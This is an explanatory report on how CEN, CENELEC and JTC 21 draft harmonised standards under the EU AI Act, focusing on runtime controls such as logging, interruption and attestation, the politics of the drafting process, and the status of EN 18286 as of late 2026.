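# European standards for AI assurance: what CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can specify about controls on running AI systems

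## What is a harmonised standard, and what is a runtime control?

European standards for artificial intelligence are technical documents that describe how a company can meet the requirements of EU law when it builds an AI system. The main law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, certain AI systems must be able to record events automatically while they run, but the Act does not specify the record's format, level of detail or protection against tampering. Standards are meant to supply such details, including those for controls that work while a system is running, such as logs and stop functions.

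### The standards bodies and the EU method

EU law recognises three European standards organisations. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, covers most products and services. CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, covers electrical engineering. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, covers telecommunications and related information technology. When one of them adopts a European Standard (EN), the national standards bodies must also adopt it as a national standard.

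AI does not fit neatly into any one of these fields. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC therefore set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21, which writes the standards for the AI Act, according to the European Commission's FAQ on the subject. CEN-CENELEC says the committee adopts international standards where suitable ones exist and writes its own where European law needs something different. ETSI has a separate committee on AI security.

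Since 1985, before the AI Act, the EU has regulated many products by putting "essential requirements" into legislation and leaving the technical solutions to standards. The legislation sets the required result, such as that a machine must not crush its operator's hand. A standard describes a way to achieve it, such as a guard of a given size at a given distance. Using the standard is voluntary, and a manufacturer with a different solution may show directly that it meets the legal requirement.

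The AI Act keeps this arrangement. Article 17 requires a provider that does not apply the harmonised standards in full to set out how else its system will comply, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. But for biometric systems on the Act's high-risk list, the use of standards affects who does the assessment. A provider that has applied harmonised standards in full may assess its own system. If it has applied them only in part, or if none exist and the Commission has issued no substitute, it must use a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. For the other uses on the list, the provider assesses its own system whether or not it applies the standards.

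### From request to presumption of conformity

A standard acquires legal effect through a chain of five steps.

1. Request. The Commission asks the standards organisations for standards on named subjects. Article 40 obliges it to cover every requirement in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which runs from Article 8 to Article 15. The European Commission lists ten subjects in its request to CEN and CENELEC, among them logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.
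2. Standard. CEN and CENELEC draft the text and adopt it. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
3. Assessment. The Commission reviews the substance of the adopted standard against the Act.
4. Citation. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal of the EU.
5. Presumption of conformity. From then on, the law presumes that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

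Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the general law on European standardisation, defines a harmonised standard as a European Standard that a standards organisation has adopted at the Commission's request for the application of EU harmonisation law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 41* reproduces the definition. The definition does not require citation in the Official Journal, so a standard can be "harmonised" while the Commission is still assessing it, though it gives no presumption of conformity at that stage.

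A provider normally has to demonstrate that its system complies. Once it has followed a cited standard, the presumption moves the burden of proof to the public authority, which can still rebut the presumption by showing that the system does not comply.

Article 40 also limits the presumption, which holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). Suppose a standard covers the general duty to record events in Article 12(1) but omits the special list of records for remote biometric identification in Article 12(3). A provider of a face-recognition system could follow every clause of the standard and would still have to prove separately that it complies with Article 12(3). The Commission can also exclude part of a standard from the presumption by citing the standard with a restriction.

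An annex at the back of a standard, by convention Annex ZA, shows what the standard covers in a table that maps its clauses to articles of the law. A clause with no entry in the table carries no presumption of conformity, even if it is excellent engineering. The table does not show how much a clause demands. One standard might prescribe a particular technique for protecting logs, while another might only require the provider to choose a technique and document the choice, and both clauses could map to the same article. Anyone who wants to know what a standard adds to the Act has to read the clauses as well as the table.

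Article 17 requires providers to run a quality management system, and the Commission has requested a standard for it. But Article 17 is in Section 3 of the chapter, and Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity only for Section 2. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this less clear. It added a passage to Article 40(2) that calls for standards to ease "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with Sections 2 and 3 and with the product laws that apply alongside the Act. The passage makes most sense if a presumption for Section 3 already exists, but the legislators did not change Article 40(1). Logging, human oversight and cybersecurity all fall under Section 2, so this problem does not affect the standards on those subjects.

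### Common specifications

If this process fails, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself and adopt them as an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets two conditions, both of which must hold. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and one of four things must have happened: the standards organisations refused the request, they missed the deadline, their standard does not adequately address fundamental rights, or it does not comply with the request. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard on the matter, with none likely within a reasonable period.

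Common specifications give the same presumption as a cited standard, but only as far as they cover the requirement. A provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as "at least equivalent", which Article 40 does not require for harmonised standards. They are also meant to be temporary, and the Commission must repeal them, or the overlapping parts, once it cites a standard on the same requirements.

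People disagree about whether common specifications work well in practice. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, points to unresolved copyright questions, which affect both public access to the specifications and their compatibility with international standards. The agency also expected fragmentation if the EU extended their use to more laws before reforming the standardisation system as a whole.

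That reform is not yet law. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would repeal Regulation 1025/2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The proposal aims to cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It would also clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and would let interim outputs support a claim of conformity. Business associations were still lobbying over the text on 3 December 2026 (SBS, *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026), so the existing regulation continues to govern the AI Act standards.

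### Which systems and which companies

The requirements of Section 2 apply only to high-risk AI systems, and Article 6 sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first covers AI systems that are products under one of the laws in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Diagnostic software that a notified body must assess as a medical device is a typical example. Since July 2026, software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

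An AI system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can argue that a listed system is exempt because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The requirements start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products.

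This scheme does not cover high-risk AI in the products listed in Section B of Annex I, which include cars, trains and aircraft. The Act's technical requirements reach those products only through their own sectoral laws. Machinery joined that list in July 2026, and the Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on standards cited under the AI Act.

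The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. A firm that sells software for ranking job applications is a provider, and the employer that runs the software is a deployer. An employer that puts its own name on the product, or modifies it substantially, takes on the provider's obligations. Providers carry most of the technical load:

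| Article | Subject | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | A continuous process that identifies, evaluates and reduces risks throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Data | Training, validation and testing data of suitable quality, with checks for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | A file, complete before release and kept current, that demonstrates compliance |
| 12 | Record-keeping | The technical ability to record events automatically over the system's lifetime |
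| 13 | Information for deployers | Instructions and transparency that let deployers interpret the output and use it properly |
| 14 | Human oversight | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | An appropriate level of each, held consistently through the lifecycle |
| 17 | Quality management | Written policies, procedures and instructions that ensure the provider complies with the Act |

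### Controls that act while a system runs

A runtime control is a technical function that records, verifies, limits or stops an AI system while it operates. The Act does not use the term, but a recital of the 2026 amendment lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards against AI systems producing intimate images without consent. A prompt guardrail is a runtime control because it inspects what a user types at the moment of use. The recital also lists measures such as data cleaning and refusal training, which shape a model before release.

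Most of the Act's requirements are not for runtime controls. Article 9 requires testing before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. Article 17 requires an organisation to have procedures. For the job-application software, a pre-release test can establish that a certain version met its accuracy threshold on a certain set of data in March, and an audit of the quality management system can establish that the provider has a procedure for investigating complaints. Neither shows what the software did with one application in October. A rejected applicant's lawyer could find this out from a log, if the provider designed it to record the right information.

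For the same reason, a management certificate is a poor substitute for a technical requirement. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, is the obvious choice for companies that want to show good governance. But the European Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match even the quality management that the Act requires, and asked for a new standard instead. Meeting a standard for managing an organisation also does not establish that a given product has a working stop function.

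Runtime controls supplement testing before release. A stop function that nobody tried before release may fail when it is needed, and a log prevents no harm by itself. The Act treats the approaches as layers. Under Article 14, human oversight should deal in particular with risks that persist after a provider has applied the other requirements. Runtime controls also matter because some AI systems go on learning after release. Article 43 lets a provider plan such changes in advance without a new conformity assessment, so the system in use may differ from the one the provider tested, within limits the provider described beforehand.

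Some measures could be either management processes or runtime controls. Article 15 mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as a way to make a system robust. A written plan listing whom staff should call is a management process, whereas a function that automatically switches to a simpler backup system is a runtime control.

Three runtime controls matter most for the European standards:

- Logging is the automatic recording of events during operation. A face-recognition system might record when each search began and ended and which database it searched.
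- Interruption means stopping a running system or moving it to a safe state, a condition in which the stop itself causes no unacceptable harm. A nurse might press a button that returns an AI-controlled infusion pump to a fixed, pre-set rate.
- Remote attestation is cryptographic evidence, which another party checks, of the software and hardware that a machine is running. A hospital might refuse to send scans to a cloud server until the server has proved that it is running the approved version of the diagnostic software.

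The Act expressly requires logging and a means of interruption. Under Article 12, in the text Osborne Clarke reproduces, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 14(4) requires that the people overseeing a system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the Act does not require an identical button on every system.

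Articles 8 to 15 do not mention remote attestation. Article 30 uses the word "attestation", but to mean proof that a conformity assessment body is competent. The nearest technical requirement, in Article 15(5), is that systems be resilient against unauthorised attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Attestation is one way to detect such an alteration, but the Act lets providers choose the means. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only with requirements in the Act, so a clause on attestation could have legal effect only by supporting a broader requirement such as Article 15(5).

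## How is a European AI standard made, and who decides what it says?

The experts who draft a standard first decide what it contains, such as whether it prescribes a format for logs or mentions attestation. National standards bodies then vote on the text. Finally, the European Commission decides whether to give the standard legal effect, but it cannot rewrite the technical content.

### From working group to Official Journal

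JTC 21 has five working groups. One advises on strategy and tries to keep the drafts consistent with each other. The other four write standards on operations (such as quality management), engineering (such as data quality and bias), "foundational and societal" matters, and cybersecurity. No group is dedicated to runtime controls. In late 2025 the foundational group was drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, while the engineering group followed a separate international project on logging, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin for people outside the committee.

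Experts join through a national standards body, so an engineer at a Danish software company would need the Danish body to appoint them. EU law also provides for four European associations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and trade unions. Some of these associations hold influential posts. Small Business Standards, for example, chairs the group on operational matters, which drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

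On 14 October 2025, for example, the operational group agreed unanimously on a draft of the quality management standard. The draft then went to public enquiry, which ran until 22 January 2026. During an enquiry, the national bodies vote on the draft, and any interested party can comment through them. Under the normal procedure, the working group then resolves the comments, and the national bodies vote again on the final text.

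| Stage | Who acts | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Experts in a working group | Write and change all of it |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, with comments from any interested party | Vote on it and propose changes |
| Comment resolution | The working group | Change it in response to comments |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Accept or reject it |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | None |
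| Assessment and citation | The Commission | Cite it, in full or with restrictions, or refuse |
| Formal objection | The European Parliament or a member state | Ask the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation |

The European Commission checks standards while they are still being drafted. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They explain the Act to the experts and warn them of defects that would prevent citation. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft that existed at the time. The cybersecurity group also sent the Commission its draft for a preview before the public enquiry.

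These previews matter because a refusal at the end causes a long delay. In 2024, the average harmonised standard took 6.1 years from request to citation, according to a Commission evaluation reported in CEN-CENELEC's *CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné*. About 1.2 of those years came after publication, because CEN and CENELEC took 0.3 years to offer the standard for citation and the Commission took 0.9 years to process it. CEN and CENELEC now offer each standard as soon as they publish it, and the Commission's processing time had fallen to 0.7 years in 2026. At that pace, a standard published at the end of December 2026 would be cited in the Official Journal in about September 2027, less than three months before the Act's requirements start to apply to the uses in Annex III.

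Some texts start outside JTC 21, in SC 42, the joint AI committee of the global standards bodies ISO and IEC. CEN and CENELEC can adopt what SC 42 produces. ISO leads the international logging project, ISO/IEC 24970, and planned to open a three-month ballot on the draft in November 2025. JTC 21's engineers could influence that ballot only through their national standards bodies, which vote alongside bodies from the rest of the world. Much of a European logging standard may therefore come from a committee with no duty to implement the AI Act.

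### What the Commission asked for

The Commission made its first request on 22 May 2023, in a decision that the standards bodies call M/593. The AI Act was still a proposal, so the drafters began work before its wording was final. After the Act's adoption, the Commission replaced the request with decision C(2025) 3871, also known as M/613. The new decision, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), keeps the scope of the first request and aligns its technical demands with the Act as adopted.

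Its ten areas are risk management, data governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Technical documentation has no standard of its own, so CEN and CENELEC must cover it in the standards for these areas, mainly the one on quality management.

The deadline was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the Commission adopted the decision. The operational group agreed on its quality management draft six weeks after the deadline. The decision expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the requirements for Annex III uses apply. A harmonised standard requires a request from the Commission, so work that continues past February 2027 will probably need an extension. The Commission granted an extension when it replaced the 2023 request.

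The Commission gave few specific instructions on runtime controls. For logging, it asked for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12", without mentioning formats, retention or protection against tampering. It used the same sentence, with different article numbers, for human oversight and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, the drafters must also take account of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of products with digital elements. Accuracy, by contrast, has several paragraphs and its own definition. The Commission has therefore left it almost entirely to the committee to decide how much detail a log must contain or how quickly a stop function must work.

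The general conditions are more demanding. Where applicable, each standard must include "objectively verifiable criteria" and practical methods for assessing whether a system meets them. A clause that required logs to be "sufficiently detailed" would give an assessor nothing definite to check. If it instead required a system to record the time of every stop command to the nearest second, an assessor could issue a stop command and check the log.

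The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards similarly calls for clauses that leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests that are reproducible. Requirements should concern a product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources. A requirement for a stop button meets this last criterion more easily than a requirement for a quality management system.

Standards must also reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission defines as technical capability that people in the field accept as good practice. That does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. The definition gives the committee a reason to prefer established techniques, and could count against a control that few companies have deployed.

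A harmonised standard may be based wholly or partly on an ISO or IEC standard, but only if that standard is compatible with the purpose and approach of the Act, including its definitions, its obligations and "Union values". The drafters must flag any definition that differs from the Act's, and the Act's definition prevails. ISO/IEC 42001 failed such a comparison, partly because the Commission found that its concept of risk was fundamentally different. The request defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

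A clause that only refers to another standard cannot claim to cover the legal requirements that the other standard addresses. For example, a European standard could not claim to cover Article 12 merely by requiring providers to follow ISO/IEC 24970. The drafters would have to put technical requirements in the European standard itself, or CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the ISO standard with its own table of coverage.

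The request is addressed only to CEN and CENELEC, so ETSI has no mandate under it, although it has its own standard on AI security. CEN and CENELEC must try to find ways of cooperating with ETSI and must take its work into account "where appropriate", notably on cybersecurity, testing and possible specifications for individual sectors. ETSI's experts can therefore contribute ideas, but a standard that ETSI writes on its own initiative is not a harmonised standard.

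### Why the work ran late

CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in September 2024 that the work was significantly delayed. The Commission set the new deadline partly because it accepted that the subject was "technically complex and novel". When its officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the drafts' structure and scope, how detailed the technical requirements were, and how the standards related to each other. These defects are serious because the standards are supposed to work together, and correcting one draft can mean reopening another.

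Disagreement also slowed the committee down. The law firm CMS observed in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that consensus was proving particularly difficult on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. It also pointed out that standards in many fields are optional and help companies make their products work together, whereas these are supposed to show that companies comply with a mandatory law. A disputed clause therefore matters more to everyone on the committee.

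The deadline was also short compared with the time harmonised standards usually take. If the average is 6.1 years, including 1.2 years after publication, then drafting and adoption take nearly five. The AI standards had two years and three months, from the first request to 31 August 2025. JTC 21 was late for the AI Act, but it would be hard to show that it was slow compared with other committees.

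### The October 2025 shortcut

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all their committees, stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. At a meeting on 14–16 October, the boards took further measures aimed at making the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

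Under the October package, JTC 21 was to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee, which would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for final comments. The package also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without a separate formal vote if its public enquiry produced a positive vote.

Several committee members objected. According to CMS, critics argued that a smaller drafting circle and fewer steps weaken the "core principle of consensus", and some drafters thought the process was likely to "seriously harm standardisation". CMS says the accelerated drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and JTC 21's draft on logging, transparency and human oversight is Part 1 of its "AI trustworthiness framework". The small group therefore seems likely to have worked on the requirements for runtime controls, including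 what a system must record and how a person can stop it.

In reply, the boards described the measures as exceptional and temporary. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that the working groups still see each draft before the enquiry, that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders, and that the boards consulted the associations representing consumers, workers and other interests. JTC 21's chair also drew up an implementation plan that, according to the ETUC, takes the experts' concerns into account.

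This answers the complaint about access to the drafts fairly well, but it does less for people who want to change them. When CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Suppose a hospital association points out during the enquiry that a clause on stop functions would be dangerous for ventilators. If the national bodies still vote in favour, the clause goes into the published standard. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard or exclude the clause from the citation. If it does neither, the flawed version carries a presumption of conformity until a revision replaces it.

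The shortcut makes the enquiry closer to a yes-or-no vote, and makes the comments that experts and Commission officials give beforehand more important. Whether the shortcut was reasonable depends on the alternative. Without a standard, providers would have had to interpret Articles 8 to 15 themselves, which small companies are least able to do.

### Who is in the room

A technical committee can decide the size of a machine guard without attracting much public interest. But standards under the AI Act are also meant to protect fundamental rights, and this has made the membership of JTC 21 controversial. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, published a critical report on the committee in January 2025 and complained to the European Ombudsman that July. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that Big Tech firms in particular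 are overrepresented. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* quotes Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, telling Euronews that delegating public policy to a private body is "deeply problematic".

The Commission disputes that industry dominates the process. It cites a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also defends industry's role, since companies have technical knowledge that the work requires and are the main users of the standards.

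Neither side's claim is easy to check. CEN and CENELEC did not give Corporate Europe Observatory a list of participants, so outsiders have to rely on what experts reveal about themselves. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform that lists the national body that appointed each expert but not their employer, and the Commission has no official statistics. The "independents" category is especially hard to interpret because it could include consultants whose clients are AI companies. The campaign group wants consultants to declare their interests and name the clients they represent.

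Influence over a draft depends partly on how much time each expert can give it, so a headcount would not show who decides what a standard says. An expert whose employer pays for several days a week on a draft can propose wording, answer objections and attend every meeting, while a volunteer from a charity may have the same right to speak but far less time to use it. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part are obstacles for the four European associations, and the EU funds their participation. Average annual funding across all fields of standardisation is about €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental body ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union body ETUC. ANEC has experts in every working group of JTC 21, whereas ECOS mostly monitors the work from a distance.

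Corporate Europe Observatory proposed that the Commission apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which cover conflicts of interest, balanced membership and publication of members' affiliations. The Commission replied that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good argument against the ban but a weak one against publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. On publication, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

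### Who can read the texts

National standards bodies sell European Standards, and the revenue helps explain why CEN and CENELEC protect their copyright. Anyone who wants to read a standard normally has to buy it, whether they are a provider that wants to follow it or a rejected job applicant who wants to know what it required the employer's software to record.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made this arrangement harder to maintain. In *James Elliott Construction* (October 2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and linked this to the Commission's duty to monitor closely how they are made. In case C-588/21 P (5 March 2024), it ruled in favour of two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, after the Commission had refused them access to harmonised standards. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because citizens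 must be able to read the law. The Commission noted in its 2025 request that the AI standards may be subject to access requests on the same grounds.

CEN and CENELEC have since accepted part of the principle. In *CEN and CENELEC's response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025), they embraced "free readability" of harmonised standards but insisted on copyright and intellectual property. Letting people read a standard for free is a smaller concession than letting them copy or redistribute it.

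The judgment leaves it unclear whether the public has a right to read drafts. The Commission says a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. Until then, in its view, the ruling does not apply to the text, and it never applies to the minutes, agendas and contributions behind it. The Commission argues that, unless another overriding public interest exists, it must refuse requests for such papers because releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In practice, people gain a right to read a standard at about the time they can no longer change it. The public enquiry is the main exception, which is another reason the handling of comments matters.

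Confidentiality rules reinforce the effect. CEN-CENELEC's regulations restrict working documents to participating bodies, and its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what, or who they work for, without consent. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that minutes and participant lists exist and that the experts involved can see them.

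Corporate Europe Observatory then asked the Commission for the minutes of one working group and for the experts' affiliations. In August 2025 the Commission answered that the responsible department did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. It has also stated that five officials from its AI Office can log in to JTC 21's folders. The Commission evidently does not count having access to a document on someone else's platform as holding it. The group did not ask for a formal review of the refusal, so this position went untested.

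### The Ombudsman's decision

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the group's complaint on 26 September 2025. In a letter of 30 April 2026, which appears in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court had ruled on finished and approved standards but had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require disclosure of minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She therefore asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

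In a decision on 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, it meaningfully reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, and it is working to increase civil society participation. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised the request.

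The finding supports the Commission's claim that it has real control over the process, an issue central to the complaint. But the Ombudsman examines how EU institutions behave, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside that remit, so the finding does not establish that the committee's membership is balanced. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so the minutes and affiliations remain closed unless the Commission or the standards bodies choose to act.

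### The 2026 reform proposal

In October 2026 the Commission proposed to regulate some aspects of the standards bodies' structure and procedures, which it had earlier told the Ombudsman were "internal matters". The reform would strengthen the duty of European and national bodies to give small companies, civil society, academia and public authorities an effective part in the work. It would also introduce new requirements on transparency and accountability, according to *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026).

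The proposal would also write the Court's rulings on free access into law and create repositories where companies and citizens could obtain standards developed under EU law. This would remove one compliance cost for small providers. It would not by itself make the drafts public, which the campaigners want most.

To reduce delay, the Commission also proposes to set clearer deadlines, make wider use of technical specifications from outside the three recognised bodies, and let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. This could bring in groups that already work on a narrow technique such as remote attestation. Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, expects open-source communities to benefit significantly, and says the reform is partly a response to the old system's poor fit with fast-moving software. According to The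 Brussels Times, the Commission also wants a new Expert Centre on European Standardisation to steer work across policy areas.

These aims partly conflict. The Commission wants to cut the average time by two years, but more participants and more publicity tend to lengthen a discussion, as JTC 21's experience suggests. Small companies have reason to worry about which aim will take priority. SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for it to give small firms stronger representation. The current AI request is due to expire in less than three months, so the new rules are unlikely to arrive in time to change how JTC 21 writes its first standards.

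## Which AI Act standards exist now, and what legal force do they have?

As of December 2026, EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only standard that gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. It governs how a provider organises its work. The standards on logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, which could specify runtime controls, are still drafts with no legal force.

By July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 others, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. Several of the published documents are technical reports, which contain information rather than requirements. Another, EN 18274, is a full European Standard on the competences of professional AI ethicists, but the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act.

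### The position in December 2026

As of 21 October 2026, one harmonised standard for the Act had been published and all the others were still under development, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

| Number | Subject | Article served | Stage | Latest dated step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17, with parts of 11 and 72 | Cited | Citation, 14 October 2026 |
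| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft | Unfinished on 21 October 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | 10 | Draft | Unfinished on 21 October 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10, through prEN 18284 | Draft | Unfinished on 21 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft | Unfinished on 21 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft | Unfinished on 21 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft | Unfinished on 21 October 2026 |
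| Unclear (prEN 18229-2 in 2025) | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Draft | Unfinished on 21 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft | Unfinished on 21 October 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43, by subject | Draft | Unfinished on 21 October 2026 |

The Luxembourg sheet lists the drafts but not the stage each has reached. The prefix "prEN" doesn't show the stage either, because prEN 18228 already had it in October 2025, when it was only a working draft. Most rows therefore give the date of the research service's check. A draft may have passed its enquiry or been adopted since then, but a second citation in the Official Journal before the new year is very unlikely. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation, and at that pace a standard adopted the day after the check would be cited in late January 2027.

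JTC 21 does not expect the Commission to cite every document in its programme. In October 2025 it distinguished between primary standards, which each have an Annex ZA, and supporting standards, which supply methods. The supporting standards include the one on bias, the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, and methods for measuring the accuracy of language-processing and computer-vision systems. A provider could follow a supporting standard in full without gaining a presumption of conformity. JTC 21 also plans a technical report on how the standards fit together, but it will contain no requirements and give no such presumption, according to StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards*.

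### Why older documents use different numbers

In October 2025, prEN 18229 had two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, JTC 21 had split the old Part 1 into three, so "prEN 18229-2" now covers transparency. The Luxembourg sheet lists no draft with accuracy and robustness in its title, but it includes only "major" standards, so the draft may continue under a number the sheet omits.

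Standard numbers in older texts can be unreliable. The 2025 draft of the quality management standard refers to prEN 18229-2 for methods of testing accuracy, but that number now belongs to the transparency draft. It also uses 18284 for both the dataset standard and the conformity assessment framework. Luxembourg lists the framework as 18285.

The split into three standards may also save time, because the Commission can cite the one on logging even if the experts are still arguing about human oversight.

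### From enquiry to citation

The public enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to the reference website Longterm Wiki, and ran until 22 January 2026. The national bodies' formal approval vote then closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The standard therefore seems not to have taken the October 2025 shortcut, and the working group could change the text in response to comments before the vote.

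CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Both dates come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission announced the publication five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es.

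The Commission cited EN 18286 less than three and a half years after its first request in May 2023, compared with an average of 6.1 years. The citation came three months after adoption, against an average of more than eight months in 2026. Commission officials had reviewed the drafts, which probably helped. If they can repeat this, a standard adopted at the end of December 2026 would be cited in about April 2027 instead of September.

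### What EN 18286 covers

The table in Annex ZA of the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), shows what JTC 21 intended the standard to cover, though the committee could still change the table before adoption. The draft has clauses for every item that Article 17(1) requires in a quality management system, including a compliance strategy, design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and a clear allocation of responsibility. Clause 9.4 also covers Article 72, which requires providers to monitor their systems after release.

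The gaps are larger than they first appear:

- Articles 10 and 12 to 15, on data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, have no entry.
- Risk management has only a conditional entry. The standard covers the duty to include it in the quality system if the provider already has a risk management system that complies with Article 9. The standard for that system, prEN 18228, is unfinished.
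- For technical documentation, the table includes only the first sentence of Article 11(1), on completing and updating the file. It omits the provision on what the file must contain.
- The table marks Article 17(2) "Not covered". That paragraph lets providers scale the system to the size of their organisation, so a small company that simplifies its procedures cannot rely on the standard to show that it has simplified them acceptably.

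Some of the draft is advice. Under Annex A, a provider "should" consult people whom its system might harm, such as job applicants from groups that hiring software could disadvantage. The annex is informative, so a provider can skip the consultation and still conform to the standard.

The draft table also makes the uncertainty about Article 17 more serious. Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity only for Section 2, and the table's only entry from that section is the first sentence of Article 11(1). On a strict reading, the first cited standard therefore gives a presumption of conformity with only that sentence.

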